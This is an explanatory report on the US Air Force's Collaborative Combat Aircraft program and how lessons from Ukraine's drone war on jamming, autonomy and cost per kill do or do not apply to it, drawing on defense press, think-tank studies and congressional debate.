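# Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War in the US Debate over Collaborative Combat Aircraft

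## The aircraft program and the drone war it is compared with

Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCAs, are uncrewed, partly autonomous jets that the US Air Force is buying to fly with its crewed fighters. Anduril and General Atomics are building the first models. The program took shape during the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides use small, cheap drones in enormous numbers and constantly jam each other's radio signals. Advocates and critics of CCAs both cite that war, but its relevance depends partly on how closely CCAs resemble the drones used in it.

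### What the aircraft are for

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), a short briefing for members of Congress, lists the jobs the Air Force has in mind for the aircraft. They include fighting other aircraft, striking ground targets, surveillance, finding targets for others to hit, and electronic warfare (using radio energy to detect, disrupt or deceive an enemy's systems).

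In May 2025 the Air Force published a chart of its fighters that listed the first CCAs' primary mission as "air superiority", meaning enough control of the air to operate without prohibitive enemy interference. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Reveals Range and Inventory Goals for F-47, CCAs* took this to mean that they will largely carry missiles for the crewed fighters they accompany, giving each pilot more shots per flight. An Air Force planner quoted by Aviation Week early in the program also mentioned "off-board sensing", in which a CCA detects a target with its own sensors and passes the information to a pilot elsewhere. A CCA fitted for jamming would transmit radio noise or false signals to prevent an enemy receiver from using the signal it needs. CCAs could also serve as decoys. Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, has said that they could help partly by confusing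 enemy aircraft, and the Congressional Research Service adds that a mixed fleet might overwhelm air defenses.

It is less clear how much of this the first aircraft will do. Breaking Defense's *The autonomous CCA wingmen of 2030 may look nothing like today’s assumptions* predicts an aircraft that jams on one flight and relays targeting data on the next, but it relies heavily on an executive at Honeywell, which has a contract to design engines for later CCAs. The same article describes the first batch as simple carriers of bombs and missiles.

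The fighter pilot gives the CCA a task instead of flying it by remote control. The task is sent over a control link, the radio or satellite connection that carries commands to a drone and data back. Software on the aircraft then works out the flight path. This is onboard autonomy, the ability to navigate, carry out tasks or track targets without continuous human commands. Breaking Defense reports that current Pentagon guidance lets the CCA manage its own flight path but requires a human pilot to authorize an attack. Nobody yet knows whether one person can supervise several CCAs while flying a fighter in combat.

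### A program designed around China

The Air Force's reasons for wanting CCAs predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), starts its account with a September 2021 speech by Gen. Mark Kelly, who then ran the command responsible for the Air Force's fighters. Kelly said the existing fighter fleet "will not succeed" in plausible scenarios for a war with China in the Taiwan Strait.

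He worried about the size and age of the Air Force's fleet. By 2022 it was less than half its 1990 size, according to research from the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, cited by CSIS. About 80 percent of its fighters had passed their designed service life, and the average fighter was about 30 years old. Replacing them one for one was hardly affordable, because the unit cost of each new generation of fighters has risen more than tenfold every 20 years on average. The factories and suppliers behind the F-35, the newest American fighter in production, could build only about 150 a year, and buyers waited two or three years for delivery, so an air force that lost many jets in a war with China could not replace them in time.

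An aircraft without a pilot needs no life support, cockpit displays or ejection seat, which makes it simpler and cheaper to design. The Pentagon had been working on the idea for about a decade through six research projects, including Skyborg, run by the Air Force, and Air Combat Evolution, run by the research agency DARPA. In 2023 an Air Force official spoke of eventually buying 1,000 CCAs, based on two for each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, explained the reasoning in 2024, saying "we can never afford" enough crewed combat aircraft to keep a numerical edge over China, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

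Ukraine has only a small part in this history. CSIS cites the invasion in its account of the fleet's problems, both as a sign that large wars have returned and as a starting date for counting how long a new F-35 takes to arrive. It does not trace the CCA's design to the use of drones in Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service briefing explains the program in terms of shrinking fleets and China's long-range missiles and air defenses, and does not mention Ukraine.

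### From first contracts to production

Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman received initial design contracts in 2024. On April 24, the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft for Increment 1, the first batch. Anduril built on the design for a large drone called Fury, which it had acquired by buying a smaller firm, Blue Force Technologies. General Atomics adapted an experimental aircraft, the XQ-67A. The General Atomics prototype first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October. CSIS calculated that the CCA program would spend more in its first two years than its six predecessors combined had spent in ten.

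On June 17, 2026, the Air Force awarded Anduril and General Atomics contracts to finish development and begin production, four months ahead of schedule. According to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026), the Air Force had reconsidered the three losing bidders from 2024 but stayed with the two incumbents because they had shown they could meet its cost and schedule requirements. The program's head said the designs were "fundamentally the same aircraft" as the prototypes, with changes to meet operational needs.

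The software is on a separate track. The 

 for now is a pool of six approved companies, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, are competing to become the main supplier, and the Air Force plans to choose one by summer 2027. A common standard that the government owns lets any of the companies' software run on either aircraft.

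In its June announcement, the Air Force promised more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The near-term target grew in September. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026), Troy Meink, the current Air Force secretary, said that the service intends to have at least 500 in service by 2032 and that aircraft were already coming off both production lines. General Atomics' aircraft is now called the FQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril's is called the FQ-44A Fury.

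The Fury fired a missile in July and the Vengeance fired one in November. The targets were digital, so the tests showed that the aircraft can release a missile safely but showed little about how they would perform in combat. Both were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The general in charge of Air Force maintenance said of upkeep, "We're just starting to develop the sustainment framework," according to Harper's *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones* (2026).

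Increment 2 is still at the concept stage. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that nine companies had won contracts for early concepts, and in July 2026 the Air Force expected that work to last about ten more months and leave roughly six designs. Breaking Defense's *Air Force plans downselect for second CCA batch next year* reports that the designs could range from cheap aircraft to "exquisite" ones, the military's word for advanced and expensive. Planners first wanted a high-end stealthy aircraft, then reconsidered after wargames, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*.

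Much of the argument is about how readily a commander could accept losing a CCA. An expendable aircraft makes a single flight, while an attritable one is meant to come back but costs little enough that some losses are acceptable. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, described CCAs in DefenseScoop's *Air Force could tap up to 6 vendors for second increment* (2026) as "optionally attritable", with a long service life if commanders want it.

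### The drones over Ukraine

The word "drone" covers several very different kinds of machine in Ukraine. Molloy describes the main classes in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on 38 interviews with Ukrainians and Australians.

Camera quadcopters are the most familiar type of drone. Many began as consumer products, such as the Mavic made by the Chinese company DJI. They hover over enemy positions, show commanders who is there and help artillery crews correct their aim. One soldier told Molloy that a Mavic flies about 3 kilometers as sold, but that better antennas and signal boosters can take it 15 kilometers out and back if nobody jams it.

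First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The pilot usually wears goggles and flies the drone into its target. FPV drones attack vehicles and chase individual soldiers. Some trail a thin glass fiber that carries the pilot's commands in place of radio. In January 2026 these fiber-optic models typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometers, and according to later reports, some can reach 40 to 50.

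One-way attack drones carry larger warheads over hundreds of kilometers, and the strike destroys the drone. Russia sends the Iranian-designed Shahed against Ukrainian cities and power stations. Ukraine attacks oil refineries, ammunition depots and arms factories in return. It flew about 30,000 long-range missions in 2025.

The larger reusable drones include fixed-wing scouts and heavy multirotors such as the Vampire, which carries up to 15 kilograms as far as 40 kilometers. Vampires bomb at night, lay mines and take food and ammunition to soldiers trucks cannot reach, sometimes making several trips a night.

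By 2025, more than 500 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, up from about 5,000 drones made by seven companies in 2022. (Molloy calls this a rise of 900 percent, but the 2025 total is about 900 times the 2022 total.) Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. At that rate, they would use 1,000 drones, the number of CCAs the Air Force eventually wants, in about four hours. Molloy attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties to short-range drones.

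The table compares these classes with an Increment 1 CCA. The figures for Ukraine come from Molloy, and the CCA's range comes from the Air Force's 2025 chart.

| Aircraft | Range | Speed | Reuse | Method of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera quadcopter | 3 km as sold; up to 15 km out and back if modified | Low | Yes | Operator, by radio |
| FPV drone | Typically 15–25 km for fiber-optic models in January 2026 | About 60 km/h, in one soldier's account | No | Operator, through the drone's camera, by radio or fiber |
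| One-way attack drone | Hundreds of km; Ukraine has tested some beyond 3,000 km | Mostly propeller-driven, far slower than a fighter | No | Mainly a route planned before launch |
| Heavy multirotor | Up to 40 km | Low | Yes | Operator, with satellite navigation and a night camera |
| CCA, Increment 1 | Combat radius above 700 miles (about 1,100 km) | Enough to keep up with crewed fighters, according to Anduril | Yes | Onboard software flies; a pilot assigns tasks and authorizes attacks |

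The ranges are not quite comparable, because a combat radius is the distance an aircraft can fly out, do its job and still get home. A CCA therefore covers at least twice that distance in a flight, while a one-way attack drone uses all its fuel on the outward trip. According to Breaking Defense, the main difference is organizational, in that CCAs belong with fighters and the same units assign and control both.

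### Three inferences from the war

Some officials already connect CCAs with the drone war. *USAFE boss shares ‘vignettes’ for CCA drone employment in Europe* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Lt. Gen. Jason Hinds, who commands US air forces in Europe, suggested that CCAs could shoot down one-way attack drones like those that have strayed into NATO countries during the war. He told reporters that allied fighters do this effectively now, but at a price that leaves the alliance on the wrong side of "the cost curve". He saw CCAs as only part of the answer and hoped that most of the cheaper interceptors would be ground-based.

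People who apply lessons from Ukraine to CCAs draw three main inferences. One is that a CCA must be able to navigate and continue its task by itself, because a drone that needs constant radio commands is vulnerable to enemy jamming.

Another argument concerns cost per kill, the total spending on a method of attack divided by the number of targets it destroys. Cheap drones in Ukraine destroy equipment worth far more than they cost. People persuaded by this argument want the Air Force to favor cheaper aircraft in larger numbers, and some want aircraft that cost much less than the current CCAs.

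The remaining inference is that what works in Ukraine would also work against China, across the much longer distances of the Pacific. Arguments about CCAs that start from jamming or cost in Ukraine usually depend on this inference too, because the Air Force began the program with a war against China in mind.

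## Does jamming in Ukraine show that combat drones need onboard autonomy?

A remotely flown drone usually depends on three radio signals: commands from its operator, the video it sends back, and the satellite signals it uses to work out its position. A jammer can target any of the three, and the effects differ.

A drone that stops receiving commands does what its maker programmed it to do, such as hover, land or fly home. An FPV pilot who loses the video feed can still send commands but cannot see where the drone is going. Losing satellite navigation matters more to a one-way attack drone flying several hundred kilometers than to a pilot who steers by landmarks. False navigation signals can be worse than noise, because the drone may follow them off course with no sign of a fault. *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025), a company profile in Fortune,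 describes drones veering away or dropping out of the sky when Russian jammers interfere.

### Why the front line favors the jammer

A jammer succeeds when its signal is strong enough at the receiver to bury the one the receiver needs. Radio waves spread out as they travel, so their strength falls with the square of the distance, and a transmitter twice as far away arrives a quarter as strong. Dividing the jammer's strength at the drone by the controller's gives the textbook jamming-to-signal ratio:

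J/S = (Pj/Pt) × (Rt/Rj)²

P is effective radiated power, the transmitter's power adjusted for how well its antenna focuses the signal toward the drone. R is the distance to the drone. The letter j marks the jammer and t the controller. When the ratio is above 1, the jammer's signal is stronger.

Suppose an FPV drone closing on a vehicle is 10 kilometers from its pilot and 1 kilometer from a jammer on the vehicle. If both transmitters have the same power, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10/1)², or 100, times as strong as the pilot's. The jammer's advantage grows as the drone gets closer to the vehicle.

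If a CCA is 20 kilometers from the fighter that commands it and 200 kilometers from a jammer of equal power, the ratio of jamming to signal is (20/200)², or one hundredth. The jammer would need 10,000 times the fighter's power to gain the same hundredfold advantage as the jammer on the vehicle. But a CCA may well fly ahead of its fighter, toward the enemy. If the jammer were only 40 kilometers from the CCA, it would need 400 times the fighter's power.

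Satellite navigation is the weak point in both cases. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometers up, so a jammer 20 kilometers from the drone has a millionfold advantage in received signal power from distance alone.

The formula assumes that the drone's antenna is equally sensitive in every direction, but a directional antenna can face the controller and pick up little from elsewhere. It also ignores jam-resistant signals, which hop between frequencies or spread over a wide band so that the jammer has to spread its power too. Hills and the curve of the earth, which the formula also leaves out, can block either transmitter. Finally, it assumes equal power, though a jammer on a truck or a large aircraft may be far more powerful than the radio it is jamming. Even so, the two cases suggest that an FPV drone near its target is in about the worst position for a radio link, and that a CCA's link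 to a nearby fighter should be harder to break.

### How drone crews in Ukraine respond

Crews have several ways around jamming that keep a human in control throughout. The simplest is to change frequency. CSIS's *Lessons from the Ukraine Conflict* describes Russian crews doing this when Ukraine jams their small drones, which works briefly until the new frequency is jammed too. Ukrainian crews also use relay stations, satellite links and mesh networks, in which each radio passes messages along so that the network survives the loss of any one radio. A relay works partly by shortening the distance in the formula. If the last transmitter is 2 kilometers from the drone instead of 10, the jammer's advantage shrinks by a factor of 25.

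Fiber-optic drones are the clearest counterexample to the idea that jamming forces drones to become autonomous. Their signals travel through a cable, where jamming cannot reach them, so the drones need no more autonomy than before. Fiber would not work for a CCA, however, because a jet flying at 900 kilometers per hour would use up a 25-kilometer spool in 100 seconds.

Other responses to jamming do move work onto the aircraft. When satellite signals fail, a drone can use inertial navigation, which estimates its position by adding up its measured accelerations and turns. Small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts over a long flight. The drone can correct the drift by matching camera images of the ground with stored ones.

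Software can also take over in the last stretch of an attack, when the link is most likely to fail because the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to any jammer protecting the target. The pilot selects a target in the video, and the software follows its image from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it, so the drone can finish the attack after the link fails. The software's task is narrow because a person has already chosen the target and the software only has to track it for a few seconds.

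CSIS concludes that these methods have let drones work even under sophisticated electronic warfare, and that electronic warfare may therefore be less decisive than some analysts predicted. The paper is based on interviews with four defense experts in March 2025, including a co-founder of Blue Water Autonomy, so it is better evidence of what experts think than of how many drones get through jamming.

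Onboard autonomy can also protect operators when the control link is working. Both armies in Ukraine trace control signals back to the operators and attack them. An operator who transmits less is harder to find, and a stealthy fighter would likewise be harder to find if it didn't have to send its CCAs a constant stream of commands.

### From the V-BAT to the CCA

The company Shield AI is the most concrete connection between jamming in Ukraine and the CCA program. It makes the V-BAT, a nine-foot surveillance drone that takes off vertically and costs about $1 million. It also makes Hivemind, software that uses a drone's sensors to navigate, plan routes and avoid threats without remote control.

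Several American firms, including Shield AI, gave Ukraine equipment to try and found that it did not work there. Shield AI's first V-BATs lacked Hivemind, and Nathan Michael, the company's chief technology officer, told Mathews that they could not operate where an enemy could jam their communications or GPS. Engineers spent about eight months building Hivemind into the aircraft, which then went through two trials in the summer of 2024. The first used seven jammers over two days to try to bring it down. In the second, it flew a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace, found a Russian surface-to-air missile system and alerted the Ukrainians, who hit it with a rocket. Ukrainian documents that Mathews reviewed record both trials as successes.

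For 2025 the company reports more than 35 missions and more than 200 Russian targets identified. That is a very small sample in a drone war of this size, and the figures come from a firm that wants Hivemind to provide half its revenue by 2028. The 2024 trials are better evidence. They show that a drone that had failed under jamming could withstand it after a redesign, but not how much of the improvement came from autonomy. Communication was also still necessary, since the V-BAT's discovery was useful only because the rocket crew was told about it.

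The step from there to CCAs is usually less explicit. In *Beyond the Airframe*, Bradley (2026), a former F-16 pilot who now works for Shield AI, makes the company's case for putting Hivemind on CCAs. He argues that the aircraft's software must keep working when "the datalink goes dark", but does not mention Ukraine. Air Force leaders made much the same argument in early 2023, saying that CCAs would have to operate "untethered" where the enemy contests the radio spectrum. The war provides a vivid example of jamming, but people who expected to fight China already had reason to worry about it.

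### What the CCA tests have covered

Hivemind first flew on the YFQ-44A, Anduril's prototype, in February 2026. According to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026), the software handled changes to its mission during the flight and completed every test point. The aircraft then switched to a second software system without landing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

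Later tests added a fighter pilot. In May, a pilot in a parked F-35 used a tablet to send orders over a beyond-line-of-sight link to an airborne MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone standing in for a CCA, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. D'Urso (2026) notes in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that crewed fighters flew beside both CCA prototypes over the summer but did not control them.

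That changed in early October, when an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in the air. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level orders and the software on the CCA turned them into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. On October 26, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the CCAs also carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range.

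The published accounts of the February flight, the July missile shot and the October flight with the F-22 do not mention jamming. The F-22 test depended on a working link, because it was meant to show that a pilot could send orders and the aircraft would carry them out. The Air Force may have tried CCAs against jammers without announcing it. It told DefenseScoop that it would release only "limited details" about December's Emerald Flag exercise and would not discuss the test plans beforehand. For now, the V-BAT's trials are the best public evidence that Hivemind can cope with jamming, but the V-BAT is a slow surveillance drone with a much easier job than a jet in air combat.

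### Flying, carrying out a task and choosing targets

The CCA program divides autonomy into parts, though people often speak of it as something an aircraft either has or lacks. In AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), the transcript of a panel at an Air & Space Forces Association conference, Col. Timothy Helfrich distinguishes flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft in the air and safe, from mission autonomy, which supplies the tactics a pilot would otherwise provide. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use CCAs, compared the mission software to a student pilot who must first learn to stay inside an assigned block of airspace and avoid other aircraft. Neither kind of software has to choose what to attack, which is a further step.

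Jamming is a strong reason for combat drones to be able to fly autonomously. A jet that cannot fly safely during a break in communications endangers everyone nearby, and one that relies entirely on satellite navigation may be unable to return to base. But these tasks require only limited autonomy, and ordinary autopilots already provide much of it.

The case for autonomy in carrying out a task is weaker and depends on the task. A CCA acting as a decoy could continue without a link. One searching for enemy aircraft could keep searching but could not tell the fighter what it had found. The targeting software on Ukrainian drones shows that a machine can complete an attack after losing contact, at least when the target is already in view.

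Jamming in Ukraine does not show that a machine should choose the target. With software that guides a drone after its link fails, a human still chooses the target beforehand. Jamming does create a temptation to hand over that choice, since a drone that cannot receive permission to fire must either select a target itself or hold fire. But the effectiveness of Russian jammers has no bearing on whether the drone would choose well.

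CCAs would need a good deal of autonomy even if nobody jammed them. An FPV pilot only has to fly one drone, but a fighter pilot would have to direct CCAs while flying an aircraft and following a battle. Proposals have ranged from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said in December that the mental load was already overwhelming operators. Jensen made a similar point in February but expected the burden to fall as the software improved. Helfrich said that pilots trying out the control tablet at first wanted to manage every detail, but asked for less information and gave broader orders after watching the software perform hundreds of times in simulation. Workload alone would have led the Air Force to choose software that flies the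 aircraft and carries out assigned tasks.

### Can the software do what jamming would require?

Even if combat drones need autonomy, it may not work. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, a summer 2025 article by Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers in the service's journal *Æther*, makes the most detailed public case against relying on it. The officers think "tactical autonomy", meaning software that does a fighter pilot's job at the leading edge of combat, is out of reach in the near term for three connected reasons.

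The difficulties with onboard autonomy start with perception. A pilot's displays can show friendly aircraft as enemies, show aircraft that aren't there and miss ones that are, and experienced pilots learn when to distrust them. Well-known demonstrations of AI in air combat skipped this difficulty. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials, software beat an F-16 pilot in simulation, but it was given the opponent's exact position, speed and direction at every moment. When software later flew dogfights in a real aircraft, the X-62A, the opposing jet continuously sent it similar information, which an enemy would not do.

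Data for training autonomous combat drones is also scarce. The article counts two documented American kills of crewed fighters in air combat since 1999, the more recent in 2017. Simulation can supply more examples, but only of situations its designers thought to include. Browne and colleagues cite a breast cancer detection program whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 percent when researchers moved it to a different hospital, a smaller change than drones would face in war.

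Last, an enemy can try to fool the software. Amateurs beat KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, in more than 97 percent of games with strategies designed to exploit its blind spots. Marines got past an experimental surveillance system by hiding in a cardboard box and by pretending to be trees. In another study, tiny alterations to radar images made target-recognition software misclassify military vehicles up to 64 percent of the time. Such systems often report high confidence when they are wrong.

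The article uses driverless cars as a warning and says that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully, but Waymo now runs a paid driverless service in several cities. However, city traffic follows rules that an enemy would not, and success there does not resolve the article's broader concern about situations unlike those the software was trained on.

A better reply is that the first CCAs do not have to do a fighter pilot's job. A human pilot judges the situation and assigns a limited task, which the software only has to carry out. The software can also improve quickly. Helfrich told the February panel that the first-day version would be a starting point, and Jensen hoped one day to report a fault after a flight and get a corrected version the next morning.

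This reply is convincing while the link works. Once a jammer cuts the link, the CCA loses the pilot's judgment and information from other aircraft, and has to rely on its own sensors and training. The three objections are strongest in this situation, which is also when autonomy is indispensable according to the argument from jamming. The V-BAT's record does little to resolve this, because finding a missile system on the ground is much simpler than making sense of a dogfight.

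Browne and colleagues would have the Air Force buy only enough early CCAs for realistic experiments, and put money into data links and other ways of controlling them from near and far. In effect, they favor protecting the connection with the human operator, as relays and fiber-optic cables do in Ukraine.

### What a CCA may do when the link fails

The Pentagon's general policy, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The January 2023 version does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force and that most autonomous weapons pass a review by senior officials.

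The Air Force has set a stricter rule for CCAs. Its announcement of the July missile shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In it, Gen. Dale White said that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot decides to release the weapon and the software performs the steps that follow. Neither specifies how broad the parameters can be, or whether a pilot could approve an attack in advance for a CCA that then loses contact.

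The announcement also says the operator keeps command "at all times", which successful jamming would prevent. In 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said that CCAs that lost communications would return to base by default, "which takes them out of the fight". Browne and colleagues object that this defeats the main purpose of having autonomous aircraft. An enemy could send a whole group of CCAs home by jamming their links or shooting down the one fighter that controls them.

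Under that default, a jammer can defeat a CCA without destroying it. More capable software would help only if the Air Force also let the aircraft stay, which would be easiest to justify for jobs that involve no weapons, such as acting as a decoy or jamming enemy radar. For a CCA that carries missiles, a human still has to send the decision to fire by radio.

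## Cost per kill and the case for cheaper aircraft

The argument for cheaper CCAs starts from the fact that crews in Ukraine can afford to have more than half of their FPV drones fail because each one costs so little. Whether that reasoning applies to CCAs depends on how an aircraft's price affects the cost per target destroyed, which is calculated differently for single-use and reusable drones.

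### Counting the cost of a kill

For an expendable drone, cost per kill is a single division:

cost per kill = price of the drone ÷ chance that it destroys its target

Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, gives unusually detailed figures from his six months on a Ukrainian FPV team. A mission used about $500 of equipment, and 43 percent of missions hit the intended target with a working warhead, so a hit cost about $1,160. He also gives a success rate of 20 to 30 percent, but that includes missions the team declined before launch, which used no drones. Faulty drones matter more to the cost, because about a quarter had a fault that kept them on the ground. If none could be repaired or reused, the cost per hit would rise to about $1,550.

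A hit does not always destroy the target. Another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone, had already struck most of the team's targets before the FPV drone was sent to finish them off. Fewer than one mission in ten made a precision strike that no other weapon could have made, so each such strike cost more than $5,000. A mortar shell costs less than $100, so a mortar is cheaper per hit than an FPV drone if the crew needs no more than about 11 shells. Jajcay advises NATO armies to spend on mortars first.

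Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, is far more enthusiastic. For the price of one Javelin, the US Army's guided anti-tank missile, an army can build more than 130 FPV drones, so even if only one in ten succeeds, it gets 13 times the effect. This comparison generously assumes that every Javelin destroys its target, but it also favors the drones by leaving out the crew's time and the work of supplying 130 of them.

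An aircraft that usually comes back needs a longer formula, because each sortie (one flight by one aircraft) uses up only part of its value:

cost per kill = (loss rate per sortie × aircraft price + operating cost + weapons fired) ÷ kills per sortie

Suppose, with invented figures, that a CCA makes one kill per sortie, fires $2 million of missiles and costs $50,000 to operate.

| Aircraft price | Loss rate per sortie | Average aircraft loss per sortie | Missiles and operation | Cost per kill |
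|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 10% | $2.5 million | $2.05 million | $4.55 million |
| $10 million | 10% | $1 million | $2.05 million | $3.05 million |
| $10 million | 25% | $2.5 million | $2.05 million | $4.55 million |

The cheaper aircraft has a much lower cost per kill if both aircraft are equally likely to survive and make the same number of kills. But that advantage disappears if saving $15 million means leaving out the features that protected the aircraft, and the enemy then shoots it down on one sortie in four. It also disappears if the cheaper aircraft survives as often as the more expensive one but makes only two-thirds as many kills.

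When losses are light, the price of the aircraft has little effect on the cost per kill, because most of the money is spent on missiles. At a loss rate of 2 percent, a kill costs $2.55 million with the $25 million aircraft and $2.25 million with the $10 million one. The case for a cheaper airframe therefore depends on expecting heavy losses.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice between expendable and reusable aircraft. A one-way aircraft has a loss rate of 100 percent. If it carried the same missiles and killed as often, it would have to cost less than $2.5 million to have a lower cost per kill than a $25 million reusable aircraft that the enemy shoots down on one sortie in ten.

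Jajcay's $1,160 hit is still not comparable with a $4.55 million kill by a CCA. *The $500 Drone That Kills a $3M Tank* (2025) attributes an estimated 65 percent of Russian tank losses to FPV drones. If one $500 drone in ten succeeded, the attacker would spend $5,000 to destroy a $3 million tank, a ratio of 600 to 1. If a CCA kill cost $4.55 million and destroyed a fighter worth as much as an F-35A, about $82.5 million, the ratio would be only 18 to 1. But no number of FPV drones could make that kill, because at 60 kilometers per hour they cannot catch a jet.

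Cost per kill is useful for choosing between weapons that can destroy the same target, but even then it can mislead. Firing an expensive missile at a cheap drone is worthwhile if the drone was heading for a power station, even though the missile costs more than the drone. A CCA can also be worth its price without killing anything. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an enemy has to use valuable missiles against a drone that carries missiles of its own.

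### The dispute over a price ceiling

Air Force researchers once hoped for much cheaper jets. The program that produced the Kratos XQ-58 Valkyrie, a stealthy drone that first flew in 2019, aimed for about $3 million per aircraft.

In June 2023 the House Armed Services Committee proposed writing price limits for CCAs into law. According to Defense One's *Air Force bristles at congressional cost limits for robot wingmen*, the limits were $3 million for an expendable CCA, $10 million for an attritable one, and $25 million for an "exquisite" one, which the military could not accept losing.

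Rep. Rob Wittman, the Virginia Republican whose subcommittee drafted the provision, defended it by arguing that the Pentagon had started programs that were supposed to be affordable, kept adding requirements, and ended up buying fewer units than planned. He also said that the three categories were originally the Air Force's idea and that his subcommittee had based the figures partly on discussions with the service.

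Kendall, then Air Force secretary, told reporters that September, "We're very opposed to those cost targets," and added that he did not know where the categories came from. Two months later he estimated that the first CCAs would cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35. The War Zone's *Loyal Wingman Drone Cost, Capability Concerns Emerge In Defense Bill* calculated this as $20.5 million to $27.5 million, which would put a CCA in or above the House's most expensive category. Yet Kendall also said the Air Force could lose "a fraction of" its CCAs without much effect on operations. The committee had tied willingness to lose an aircraft to a low price, but Kendall wanted an aircraft that was acceptable to lose even at a price the committee classed as exquisite.

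Congress dropped the caps from the compromise defense bill that December and instead required the Air Force and Navy to report CCA costs every six months, with separate entries for items such as engines, software and spare parts. The services also had to set goals and limits for costs such as the price of each aircraft and the cost per flight hour. Lawmakers complained in the accompanying report that neither service had explained how it could afford enough aircraft to carry out its plans. Congressman Wittman later said in Breaking Defense's *Wittman: No ‘reservations’ about loyal wingman CCA drones’ affordability* that he was satisfied, as long as the Air Force did not let "requirement creep" make a basic aircraft expensive.

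Kendall's estimate had risen slightly by April 2024, when he told a House subcommittee to expect $25 million to $30 million per aircraft (Klare, 2025, *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*). The Air Force now says it has beaten the goal of one-third the price of an F-35. Col. Timothy Helfrich said in March 2026 that "we are doing much better than that" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Officials Say They’re Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones*).

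Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reported in June that the CCA's actual price is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it meets the price goal. The goal is also imprecise, because it is a fraction of the F-35's price, and estimates of that price differ. Breaking Defense started from an F-35A at about $82.5 million and got a figure under $30 million for the CCA. Air & Space Forces Magazine had used an average F-35 price of about $101 million, engine included, which allows the CCA to cost up to $34 million. The goal also becomes easier to meet whenever the F-35 gets more expensive.

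Published accounts of this dispute rarely mention Ukraine. Wittman worried about the Pentagon's habit of buying fewer aircraft than it planned, and Kendall and Helfrich compared the CCA with the F-35. The war comes up more often in arguments about smaller drones.

### The case for cheaper systems

The *Foreign Affairs* essay *How to Lose the Drone War* does connect the two. It counts the CCA among American drones that are "far from cheap", at an estimated $15 million to $20 million each, below the figures Kendall gave. It also doubts that American companies could make anywhere near the 200,000 drones Ukraine uses a month.

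At $27.5 million, one CCA costs as much as 55,000 of Jajcay's FPV missions, or about eight days of Ukraine's drone use. The comparison is a poor guide to what a CCA should cost, because the two aircraft do different jobs, but it is a good reason to worry about how few small drones American factories can build. The essay doesn't recommend imitating Ukraine. It argues that cheap drones suit wars of attrition, and that the United States should decide whether it expects to fight that kind of war before it rushes to buy them.

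The Pentagon has already accepted the argument for small drones. In a July 2025 memo cited by Klare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that they "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and told the services to buy them as consumable goods. Klare sees CCAs as a separate track, in which the Pentagon buys fewer, more capable machines.

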